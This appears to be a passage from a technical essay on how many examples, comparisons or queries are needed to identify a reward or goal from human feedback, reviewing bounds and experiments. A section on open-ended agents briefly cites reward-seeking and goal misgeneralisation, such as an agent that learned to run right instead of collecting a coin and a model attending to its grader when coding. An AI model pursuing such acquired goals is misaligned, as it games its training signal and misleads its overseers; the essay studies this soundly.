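In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much different kinds of feedback help a language model correct itself. After training with right/wrong rewards, the model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. They showed the model its failed solutions to these questions, along with feedback, and asked for a revision.

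When the feedback was only that the solution was incorrect, 2.1% of the revisions were valid. Adding the correct final answer made almost no difference (2.0%), perhaps because it doesn't show which step went wrong. With a model's step-by-step critique, 36.5% were valid, although only 60% of the critiques were valid. This fits the table above, but a critique can also contain mathematical knowledge that the first model lacks, so locating the error may not explain the whole gain.

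The bound also depends on what the learner can extract from a reply. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, describe a user whose K hidden requirements, such as "a comedy" and "from the 1990s", are among H candidates. Their learner, TRACE, adds one candidate requirement at a time, tries several actions that satisfy it, and keeps it if no reply contradicts it. If the learner can only detect contradictions, the number of candidates it has to test grows like H. If it can also recognise which requirement an action violated, with probability p each time, the number grows like K/p. The second result requires every wrong candidate to be incompatible with the true requirements, as "from the 1980s" is with "from the 1990s".

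With 60 candidates, three requirements and a failure probability of 0.05, the explicit formulas give 288 tests without recognition and 473 with perfect recognition. The theorem shows an advantage for recognition only above about 100 candidates. In simulations of the code-breaking game Mastermind, recognition already helped with 60 candidates. The learner tested 18 of them on average and succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 51 tests and 74% without recognition.

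### The HELiX algorithm

Xu and colleagues turn their framework into an algorithm called HELiX. In each round, it works as follows:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average verifier loss so far is within a tolerance of the lowest.
2. It looks for an action that is best under every remaining hypothesis. If there is one, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis.

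With dim for the transfer eluder dimension and N for the covering number of the hypotheses, as measured by the verifier's losses, the regret over T rounds is of order

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √dim,

up to logarithms. The rate is slower than the usual √T because the theorem assumes nothing about the loss except that it lies between 0 and 1. With the squared loss for star ratings, it improves to √(T · log N · dim).

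For the ten-step problem, the general bound ranks the kinds of feedback correctly but greatly overstates how much is needed. Regret over T rounds can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only once the full formula falls below T. That takes about 1.1 billion rounds if the learner sees the position of the first error, 2.2 million with corrections, and 17,500 with full demonstrations. The direct elimination arguments above show that the learner makes at most 190, ten and one wrong attempts, respectively.

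A problem with a large transfer eluder dimension isn't necessarily hard, either. Suppose each reply names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the other actions. The learner never learns those rewards, so the dimension can be infinite. HELiX still solves the problem after one reply, because step 2 finds an action that is best under all the remaining hypotheses. Without that step, it could keep exploring actions whose rewards no longer matter.

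### Battleship and Minesweeper

No program can list every text hypothesis, so Xu and colleagues tested an approximation that uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each turn, the model writes three hypotheses and an action for each, then scores every action under every hypothesis. If an action has the top score under all three hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, HELiX takes the action with the highest single score. The baseline writes one hypothesis and takes one action.

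In Battleship, the agent had 20 shots on each of 20 maps to sink three hidden ships. A hit that didn't sink a ship earned a hidden reward of 0.5. In Minesweeper, the agent had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares. The hidden rewards were 0.2 for a safe square, 1 for clearing the board and −0.2 for an invalid move.

HELiX earned more reward than the baseline in both games, and more than a version without the consensus step. Xu and colleagues present the rewards as curves, without totals, but they do count the text that the models processed:

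| Method | Battleship tokens | Minesweeper tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 million | 0.55 million |
| HELiX without the consensus step | 3.15 million | 2.54 million |
| HELiX | 2.81 million | 2.06 million |

HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the baseline, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. The comparison with the version without the consensus step is more informative, because HELiX did better than that version while using fewer tokens.

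### When the assumptions fail

The regret bound assumes that the true hypothesis is in the learner's set. To check this in Battleship, Xu and colleagues annotated ten games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates on 96% of turns. If misses on the other turns were independent, only 44% of 20-turn games would have no misses. The practical version of the algorithm generates new hypotheses every turn, so it can recover from a miss, but the version in the theorem never readmits a hypothesis it has eliminated.

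The bound also assumes that the learner knows the reward of every action under each hypothesis. If its reward mapping is off by up to δ, the regret bound grows by 2δ per round. With δ = 0.05, the learner may lose 0.1 per round no matter how much feedback it gets. In the experiments, the language model scored how well an action matched a hypothesis, which isn't the same as the action's reward. For example, when the hypothesis was that a ship might be near square A5, the model gave a shot at A5 the full score of 1.

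The third assumption is that feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis has the lowest average verifier loss for every action. A language model acting as the verifier can make mistakes and still satisfy this. For example, if it wrongly reports a contradiction with the true hypothesis 10% of the time but finds one with each false hypothesis 30% of the time, the true hypothesis still has the lowest average loss. If the rates are instead 30% for the true hypothesis and 10% for one of the false ones, more data make the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

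Xu and colleagues also consider a verifier that gives the true hypothesis an average loss up to Δ above the lowest. They state that this adds a term of order √Δ per round to the regret bound, which leaves out the dependence on the dimension. To keep the true hypothesis, the learner has to raise its tolerance for the average loss by Δ, and their general regret formula then gives at least 2√(3·dim·Δ) per round. For Δ = 0.01, this is 0.35 with full demonstrations but 1.1 with corrections, which makes the bound vacuous. When the feedback is the position of the first error, the bound is vacuous unless Δ is below about 0.0004.

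Li, Jiang and Li measured the effect of a weak verifier in a film recommendation task. Using fixed rules to detect contradictions, the version of TRACE without recognition gave an acceptable final recommendation in 51% of runs. Using Qwen3-4B, a small language model, instead of the rules, it did so in 12% of runs, or 8% when the model reasoned step by step first. The task's replies followed templates, which favours fixed rules, and a stronger model might do better.

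Errors in suggesting requirements did less damage. Li, Jiang and Li used reliable rules for detecting contradictions and replaced half of the requirements the learner extracted from replies with false ones. TRACE's success rate fell from 90% to 60%, while that of the best method that did not test extracted requirements fell from 23% to 8%. TRACE can reject a false suggestion after a few tests, but it has no similar protection against false contradictions, and its theorems assume there are none. By default, a requirement must pass 15 tests in a row, so if the verifier reports a false contradiction in 5% of tests, a true requirement passes all 15 only 46% of the time.

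## Reward classes without a size limit

Every bound so far assumes a limit on the reward class, such as a list of candidates, a set of features or a finite dimension. Goals stated in words have no such limit, because a text can always be longer. A learner can't generalise if it treats all rewards as equally plausible, but it can learn a reward from an infinite class if it favours some over others, such as those with short descriptions.

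### When any reward is possible

Suppose the reward class contains every possible way of dividing responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A learner that knows the labels of 999 out of 1,000 responses still has two candidates left, which differ only on the last response. In general, for every remaining candidate under which an unseen response is acceptable, there is another under which it is unacceptable and all other labels are the same, so knowing the labels of some responses doesn't help the learner determine the rest.

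No finite number of examples is enough for this class. For any m, take 100m responses, decide by coin flips which are acceptable, and draw m examples uniformly at random. The learner sees at most 1% of the responses and can only guess about the others, so its expected error is at least 49.5%. This is an average over all labellings, so at least one labelling gives the learner an expected error that high.

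All the dimensions from the earlier sections are infinite here. For any set of responses and any way of labeling them, some candidate produces those labels, so the VC dimension and the alignment dimension are infinite. By the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues, even a learner that only selects from a reference policy's proposals can't succeed. Changing the label of any single response gives another candidate, so the star number is infinite. The eluder dimension is at least as large as the star number, so it is infinite too.

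Letting the learner choose its queries doesn't help much. Hanneke and Yang, in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, note that when the class contains all reward functions, a learner can find a near-best input only if the number of inputs is finite, and the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If the inputs are 500-token responses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2,500 of them.

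A learner could also drop the realizability assumption and use a small class that may not contain r*. But if the true labels look like coin flips, even the best member of that class is wrong on about half of a large set of responses.

### Goals and planning errors

The argument above is about inputs the learner hasn't seen. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that remains even if the learner knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour depends on a planner as well as a reward. The planner is the rule that turns a reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with the behaviour if together they produce it.

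If any planner is possible, every reward is compatible with every behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
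- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An assistant that acts on the wrong pair can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward for which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, suppose one of two actions has reward 1 and the other −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it picks one, it may lose 2 compared with the better action, but if it flips a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever action is better.

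This problem arises even in a one-bit reward class. If the class contains only r and −r, no amount of behaviour can distinguish a person who maximises r from one who minimises −r. The same reasoning applies whenever two possible worlds produce identical records but require different actions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that any method based only on those records has an error probability of at least 1/2 in one of the two worlds. The method's output has the same distribution in both worlds, so its two success probabilities can't add to more than 1.

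Economists face a similar problem when they infer what people want from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behaviour as the result of a reward, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states, and explains that behaviour alone doesn't determine all three. With 100 states and four actions, the choice probabilities contain 300 free numbers. The reward alone has 400, and a person's beliefs about where each action leads can add another 39,600.

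### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the three pairs above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and show that all three are close to the simplest possible. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits. A program can run that pair to get the behaviour, and a few more lines turn the behaviour into any of the three pairs. If those lines take 200 bits, each of the three takes at most 1,000,200 bits. More data can't change the odds between compatible pairs, because they all predict the same behaviour.

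If a reasonable planner and reward fit the behaviour, so does the opposite reward with the opposite planner, and describing this reversed pair also takes only a few more bits. A learner that always chooses the shortest pair might still get the sign of the reward right, but only by a small margin that depends on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable pair is more complex than the three simple ones. They point out that a reasonable pair must specify how strong each bias is in every situation. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even within one person. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of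 years without finding a simple rule that separates goals from mistakes.

One objection is that these arguments show only that the reasonable pair is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might combine a person's real goals with their real biases. The three simple pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, and choosing the simplest pair would give the right answer.

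A reasonable pair, however, contains information that the behaviour may not. It classifies paying more for better chocolate as a preference and paying more after seeing a high number as a bias, although both are facts about what the person pays. Nobody has proved whether a short program can derive these classifications from the behaviour. If one can, a simplicity prior favours the three simple pairs only slightly, or favours the reasonable pair. If specifying the classifications instead takes 10,000 bits more than specifying the behaviour, the prior favours the simple pairs by a factor of about 2^10,000.

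Another objection is that the argument would also rule out physics. We could explain all events with an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that happens, yet physicists still seem to do well by preferring simple explanations. The cases differ because a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any explanation that predicts them correctly, whereas an assistant has to act on the reward, and pairs that make identical predictions can imply opposite actions.

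Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the pair with zero reward is still among the simplest when the measure includes running time as well as length, because its planner runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows this pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the other two pairs.

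### Assumptions that separate goals from mistakes

A learner can make progress by assuming something about the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes two ways to do this. In one, the learner starts with an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the reward together to fit the behaviour. This favours explanations in which people are nearly rational and makes the reversed pair an unlikely result.

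In the other, the learner first infers people's planner by watching them perform tasks with known rewards, then uses that planner to infer unknown rewards. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an empirical study concluded that learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps brings significant practical challenges.

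Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money, or want to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want him to win. This works only if we can tell what the parts of her decision procedure represent, which is much harder for a brain than for a program with named variables.

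We could also ask people what they want, but their answers are behaviour too, and they identify the reward only if we assume that people usually know what they want and report it truthfully. All the bounds in the previous sections depend on some assumption about how behaviour relates to the reward, such as optimal demonstrations, correct labels or Bradley-Terry votes, and so does the rest of this section.

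### Weighting the candidates

With the link between reward and feedback fixed, a learner can handle infinitely many candidates by giving them unequal weights. Before seeing any data, it assigns each candidate r a prior weight p(r), and the weights add up to at most 1. The union bound then works with a different error limit for each candidate:

error(r) ≤ (ln(1/p(r)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If a candidate's true error is above its limit, the probability that it agrees with all m labelled examples is less than e^(−m · error(r)), which is less than p(r) · δ. These probabilities add up to at most δ over all such candidates, even if there are infinitely many. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits the data has a true error within its limit.

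The learner now picks the candidate with the largest weight among those that fit. This candidate weighs at least as much as r*, which also fits, so its error is at most ε if

m ≥ (ln(1/p(r*)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With equal weights of 1/|R|, this is the earlier bound in log |R|. For an infinite list, the learner could give the i-th candidate a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), since these weights add up to 1. If r* is the millionth candidate, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner needs 645 examples. It would need 369 if the list stopped at a million candidates and had equal weights.

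The same change works for demonstrations. If Joshi and colleagues' learner starts with the weights p(r) instead of equal ones, the total weight never exceeds 1, and after M mistakes the weight of r* is 2^M · p(r*). It therefore makes at most log₂(1/p(r*)) mistakes.

This is consistent with the impossibility result, because every prior gives most rewards a tiny weight. There are 2^1,000 ways to label 1,000 responses, and at most 2^980 of them can have a weight of 2^(−980) or more. So at most about one labelling in a million contributes 980 bits or less to the bound, whereas under equal weights every labelling contributes 1,000 bits. If there are infinitely many responses, most labellings have weight zero, so their bound is infinite.

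### A goal of 500 tokens

Description length gives a systematic way to choose the weights. If a language describes every reward in bits, and no complete description is the beginning of another, then the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1 and form a valid prior. A reward with an L-bit description contributes a term of L bits in the mistake bound and L · ln 2 in the sample bound.

Suppose the description is a text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token takes log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, so the whole text takes about 8,300 bits. Stating the text's length first, so that the learner knows where it ends, adds about 18 bits. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 58,000 labelled examples.

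Ignoring constants, the same number of demonstrations is enough. If the constants in Joshi and colleagues' theorem also hold for unequal weights, about 1.3 million demonstrations are enough.

The class of all texts is infinite, and so is its VC dimension if a text can list any set of acceptable responses. No single sample size works for every text. A 5,000-token goal needs about 576,000 examples at the same accuracy, and longer goals need more.

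A better code describes ordinary goals in fewer bits. Treating all 100,000 tokens as equally likely wastes bits, since most sequences of tokens are nonsense. If a language model encodes the goal's text at an average of 4 bits per token, a 500-token goal takes 2,000 bits and the learner needs about 14,000 examples. The model has to be fixed before the learner sees the data, and unusual goals take more bits under this code.

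### Compressed reward models

The same bound applies to neural networks that compress well. Suppose a reward model with 8 billion parameters is trained from a public model, and the changes can be described in a million bits. If the public model doesn't depend on the training comparisons, the bound can use this description, which is 256,000 times shorter than the full list of 32-bit weights.

People often disagree about comparisons, so even a good reward model makes some errors on the training data. A version of the bound that doesn't assume realizability is

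true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/p(r)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For a million bits, 100 million comparisons and δ = 0.01, the added term is 0.06. A model that is wrong on 25% of the training comparisons is then wrong on at most 31% of new ones, which is better than guessing. With only a million comparisons, the added term is 0.59 and the bound is vacuous.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed non-vacuous bounds of this kind for language models with up to 849 million parameters. They restricted training to a small set of directions in the space of weights, which made the trained models easy to compress. These bounds apply to text prediction, not to the accuracy of a reward model.

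### What an unlimited class costs

The learner can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a finite class, but for an unlimited class that number depends on the length of the unknown r*. If the examples have yes/no labels, the learner can still tell when to stop, because the error limit holds for every candidate that fits the data. For example, if the shortest text that fits 58,000 examples has 100 tokens, its error is at most 2%. A learner that checks repeatedly only has to divide δ among its checks, which adds a small logarithmic term.

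Demonstrations don't allow such a check. A text that accepts every answer fits all demonstrations, but so might a very long text that accepts only one particular answer to each prompt. The learner is never told whether its own answers are right, so it can't rule out the long text. Its mistakes are limited, but it can't determine the limit.

*Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) constructs a class that a program can learn, even though the number of examples required grows too fast for any program to compute an upper limit. The learning program always returns a member of the class, and another program can check whether a given hypothesis belongs to it.

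The bound also depends on the language used to describe the reward. A description in one general-purpose programming language can be converted to another by adding a translator, so the two lengths differ by at most the translator's length, which can be any number of bits. A million-bit translator can add about 6.9 million examples to the bound at ε = 0.1. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, someone could design a language in which the intended goal is the single symbol 0. For goals written as text, the language includes the rule that turns the text into rewards. If that rule gives "be polite" a different meaning from the one the writer intended, the 500-token text may describe the wrong reward.

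Finding a short description that fits the data may be infeasible, because there are 10^50 texts of just ten tokens and no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every object. The bound still holds if the learner finds a longer description that fits, but it requires more examples. If the shortest text has 500 tokens and the learner finds one with 1,000, the bound requires about 115,000 examples instead of 58,000.

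Short descriptions don't make active queries efficient either. In the earlier classes where each reward accepts a single response, that response might be a password of eight lowercase letters. Specifying the password takes about 38 bits, but finding it by asking about one password at a time may take 209 billion yes/no questions.

### No single dimension for chosen queries

The password example shows that description length doesn't determine the number of queries. In *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) study a learner that picks inputs, sees their rewards and tries to find an input with nearly the highest reward. They prove that no dimension of the usual kind, such as the VC dimension or the eluder dimension, determines which classes are learnable in this setting. Whenever a dimension of this kind is at least d, the rewards that the candidates give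 to some finite set of inputs are enough to prove it.

The proof starts with any class whose dimension is at least d and chooses d inputs that show this. It then picks one other input and changes its reward under every candidate, so that the reward encodes which of the other inputs is best. In the password example, the digits of this reward would spell out the password. A learner now needs at most two queries. It queries the changed input, reads off the best of the others, and queries that one to check which of the two has the higher reward. The rewards of the d chosen inputs haven't changed, so the dimension is still at least d, however large d is.

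Even when two queries are enough, a learner may not be able to find them quickly. Brukhim and colleagues construct another class in which two queries always suffice, but no fast algorithm can find the best input unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that RP = NP, because it would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Finding a candidate that fits the data is easy in this class, so the hard part is choosing what to query.

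Hanneke and Yang define a class of rewards on the real numbers and prove that the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle whether it is learnable. The class is learnable under one additional axiom but not under another. Any complete test for learnability would therefore have to depend on such axioms. For rewards that are only 0 or 1, however, they find a measure, related to the teaching dimension, that determines the number of queries.

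Two assumptions limit how much these results matter for human feedback. Hanneke and Yang's theorem requires infinitely many inputs, but the number of texts below any fixed length is finite. Their theorem and the proof about dimensions also assume that the learner sees exact rewards. Noise can obscure information encoded in a reward's digits, and Brukhim and colleagues show that some classes can be learned with one query when there is no noise but become unlearnable with enough of it.

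*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) shows that a different measure, the fractional covering number, determines learnability in a general model of such problems. Suppose the learner guesses one input at random without any data, using the distribution that maximizes the worst-case probability of a nearly optimal guess. The fractional covering number is 1 divided by that probability. It is 209 billion for the password class and 1 for the cut-offs on quality scores, where the highest score is always a best choice. For the class of all rewards on infinitely many inputs, it is infinite.

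## Whether open-ended agent goals make the bounds vacuous

Language models now act as agents on tasks that nobody listed in advance, such as running a company's software. If such an agent can have any goal at all, the learner faces a reward class without a size limit. This suggests an argument that reward-identification bounds have no content for these agents:

1. The goal of a language-model agent can be anything that language can express.
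2. A reward class that covers all these goals has enormous or infinite complexity.
3. The guarantees that matter are the ones that hold for every reward in the class.
4. Therefore, no useful guarantee exists for identifying an agent's goal.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because every step needs a qualification. But identification can also fail for reasons unrelated to the size of the class. The class may not contain the true reward, or the available questions may not distinguish between two of its members.

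### Intended goals and acquired goals

An agent's goal can mean the goal its designers or users intend, or the goal the agent acquired in training. The bounds so far mostly concern intended goals, since r* is the reward of the person who gives the feedback. Even if a learner identified that reward perfectly, an agent trained on it could still pursue something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

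For intended goals, premise 1 is too strong. A person can state most of what they want from a task, so the learner only has to resolve what the instructions leave open. If that is 20 yes/no questions, there are about a million candidate goals, and 20 answers identify the right one. However, nobody can foresee every situation an open-ended agent will meet. Someone who asks an agent to run a shop probably hasn't said what to do when a supplier offers a bribe. New kinds of situations raise new questions, so the number grows past 20.

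The same theorems can apply to acquired goals if we treat the agent as the expert. Its actions are then the demonstrations, and r* is the reward that explains them. Training makes some goals much more likely than others. For example, an agent trained to write code is more likely to acquire a goal about passing tests than one unrelated to code. But nobody knows these probabilities or can restrict the agent's goal to a class small or simple enough to give useful bounds.

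An agent may also lack a single goal that covers all situations. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but think about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, when it writes code. A reward function can represent this by depending on context, but it then takes more bits to describe.

### Which differences between goals matter

Premise 2 is true of the VC dimension and most of the other measures, but a learner that only has to act well can ignore many differences between goals. For example, some classes with infinite VC dimension have an alignment dimension of 0.

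Suppose an agent will face 10,000 choices between two actions. Even if it could have infinitely many goals, they lead to at most 2^10,000 patterns of behaviour, so the learner needs at most 10,000 bits to identify the right pattern. This limit alone doesn't save any labelling, because a person might have to label all 10,000 choices. The learner needs fewer labels only if the plausible goals agree on most choices. If they disagree on only 30, 30 labels are enough.

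When an agent is open-ended, it is hard to know which differences between candidate goals will matter. Two goals can agree on every choice so far and differ on a new kind of choice. For example, a learner that has never seen a funny response can't infer how much humour is worth. A more capable agent also has more options, including some on which the goals differ.

Infinite complexity doesn't make every bound vacuous, even when every difference matters. The class of all texts is infinite, but the description-length bound for a 500-token goal is about 58,000 labelled examples.

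### Worst cases, averages and individual rewards

Premise 3 requires a worst-case guarantee, which must hold even for the hardest reward in the class. An average-case guarantee only has to hold on average over rewards drawn from a prior distribution, which can require far fewer questions. In the class of 1,024 rewards that each accept one response, a learner may need 1,023 yes/no questions in the worst case. If the prior gives the first reward a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, a learner that checks the rewards in this order needs about two questions on average.

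*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee relative to such a prior. The learner chooses the state from which an expert starts each demonstration. The expert may make mistakes, but the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. The learner stops when its policy has regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability is over the rewards that remain plausible.

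This target lets the learner skip irrelevant questions. In one of Bajgar and colleagues' grid worlds, the learner doesn't know the rewards of mud, water and lava. Once it knows that walking round the lava is better than walking through it, it doesn't need to know how much better. They also show that an earlier method, which queried states where the expert's action was hard to predict, could query the same state forever. If two actions there are equally good, the expert's choice stays unpredictable however much the learner knows about the reward.

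The best reason to require a worst-case guarantee is that a learner can do well on average and still fail in the dangerous cases. If δ = 0.01 and the harmful goals have a combined prior weight below 1%, the learner can fail on every one of them and still meet its target. This matters most for acquired goals, since a wrong prior could give little weight to the goal that training produced.

No fixed sample size gives a worst-case guarantee for the class of all rewards. Instance-dependent guarantees, such as the description-length bounds, are a compromise. They still cover a harmful goal with a small prior weight, but they require more examples for it.

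### Testing a finished agent

A different kind of guarantee doesn't use a reward class. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) replaces the single reward with a large population of requirements called proxies. Each proxy consists of a way to measure loss, a distribution of situations and the highest acceptable loss. One proxy for a driving program might measure how closely it imitates people on ordinary roads, and another how often it crashes when there is a hazard. Because each proxy has its own limit, slightly better imitation on ordinary roads can't outweigh worse handling of rare hazards, as it could if a developer averaged everything into one score.

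This framework has two sample sizes, the number of proxies and the number of examples. To test a finished agent, an evaluator draws proxies at random, draws new situations for each one, and accepts the agent only if its average loss is within the threshold on all of them. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out, with confidence 1 − δ, that the agent exceeds the threshold by more than γ on more than a fraction ε of all proxies. It is enough to use

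(2/ε) · ln(1/δ) proxies, with ln 2/(2γ²) situations for each.

For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, this is 185 proxies with 35 situations each, or 6,475 examples. Thirty-five situations per proxy are enough because the test only has to catch each serious violation half the time. If there are many violations, it will almost certainly catch at least one.

The formula contains no measure of complexity because the agent is fixed before the evaluator draws the proxies. It holds however long or strange the agent's goal is, so premises 1 and 2 don't affect it. But it only certifies the agent's behaviour on the population of proxies. It doesn't identify the goal, and a failed test doesn't produce a better agent.

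Learning from proxies is harder, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many proxies it takes in general. For a finite class of models, the earlier union bound applies with proxies in place of examples if the learner knows exactly which of the sampled proxies each model satisfies. If some model in the class satisfies every proxy, and a million bits are enough to specify any model, the bound at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 is about 14 million proxies, compared with 185 for testing one finished model. Writing a proxy also takes more work than labelling an example.

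The distinction between proxies and examples is useful for judging reward models on new kinds of prompts. Suppose a reward model is accurate enough on each of 20 randomly chosen kinds of prompts that its developers held out of training. With 95% confidence, this shows only that it fails on at most 14% of all kinds. Testing a million prompts of each kind would not lower that figure, because the number of kinds tested limits the guarantee.

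The guarantee also depends on the quality of the proxy population. If most proxies are near-duplicates, a model can satisfy 95% of them and still fail at something important. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write the proxies, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test.

### How many bits a safe reward needs

The step to the conclusion, number 4 in the list, treats the lack of a useful upper bound as evidence that learning fails. Only a lower bound can show that. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove one for a very capable agent that maximises a fixed reward. The designers choose this reward before the agent learns about its environment, and it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. To keep true performance at or above a safety threshold V, the chosen reward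 must contain at least

(1/p) · [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about r*. Here p is the highest average probability with which an informed agent can bring about any one particular outcome. The number q is roughly the true performance that results from maximising a reward chosen without any information about r*. More exactly, it is the mean of that performance plus half its standard deviation.

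With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits, but the factor 1/p can make the total much larger. A reward that marks a single safe outcome is useless if the agent can't bring that outcome about, so it has to mark roughly 1/p safe outcomes before one of them is likely to be attainable. If p is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits.

A comparison supplies at most one bit, so a million people who each answered one comparison a minute, eight hours a day, would need at least five days to supply 2.3 billion bits. If p is one in a trillion, they would need at least 13 years.

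These numbers depend on the strong assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one outcome is good then gives no information about an almost identical outcome, as in the class of all possible labellings.

Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that have equal rewards, so that p becomes the probability of reaching some outcome in a group. Suppose a group contains a billion outcomes, and the agent can reach each of them in only one environment in a million. If the environments where it can reach one outcome are unrelated to those where it can reach the others, the agent can almost always reach something in the group, so p is close to 1 and the bound falls to about 2.3 bits. If it can reach every outcome in the same environments, p stays at one in a million and the bound is 2.3 million bits.

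Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much, but their calculation assumes the second case. The first case seems closer to the truth for a goal such as keeping the lights on, which an electricity company can achieve in many ways.

They also suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might need millions or billions of such outcomes. This overstates what their formula requires. Writing out a whole outcome may take terabytes, but if one outcome in N is safe, picking out a safe one takes only about log₂ N bits. For N = 10^300, that is about 1,000 bits.

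The theorem doesn't apply if people can correct the reward later, because they then only have to judge the outcomes that turn out to be attainable, not every possible one. It also doesn't apply to an agent that optimises less strongly. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with even a tiny amount of information about r* can do better than the best policy chosen without any, provided a penalty keeps the agent close to that policy. Developers often use a similar penalty when training language models.

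### Lower bounds that grow with the number of objectives

Another lower bound concerns the number of things people want. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective assigns every state of a task a number between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of every objective are within ε of each other. Nayebi gives a lower bound of order

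M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits for the hardest cases, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people will have to agree on a short list.

The formula alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. For one person, one AI system, 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, it gives about 27,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes, before constants. For a million objectives, it gives about 3 megabytes. The bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives, M, is astronomically large, for example if every state of a large task has its own objective.

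In the earlier version of the work, Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, the factor M arises because the proof uses M separate copies of one problem, so agreement on one objective doesn't help with any other. Human objectives overlap more than this. For example, someone who knows that a person values honesty in business letters can guess a good deal about what that person wants in a job reference.

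The factor N² is also avoidable in some natural cases. Suppose 1,000 people each hold one number and want to agree on the average to within 0.01. If each person sends their number to a coordinator, who sends back the average, this takes about 14,000 bits, while the formula for one objective gives 6.6 million bits.

For a narrower set of protocols, Nayebi's bound also grows with D, the number of states in each task. In these protocols, agents first reach a common prior in a particular way, and each bit of a message can change anyone's beliefs by only a limited factor. If D is a billion and the agents' priors differ by 0.1 on Nayebi's scale, two agents need about 400 billion bits for 1,000 objectives. This doesn't rule out another kind of protocol that uses fewer bits.

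The general upper bound is of order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. With the same numbers and δ = 0.05, this is about 5 × 10^17 messages, while the general lower bound is 27,000 bits. Together, the two bounds barely constrain how difficult a typical case is.

People don't have to supply every bit by answering questions. A commenter on *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of this research on the forum LessWrong, points out that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10^15 bits, and that some bits are much easier to get than others. Most of that text has nothing to do with any particular person's wishes, but a small fraction of it would contain far more than 27,000 bits.

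### When the feedback model is wrong

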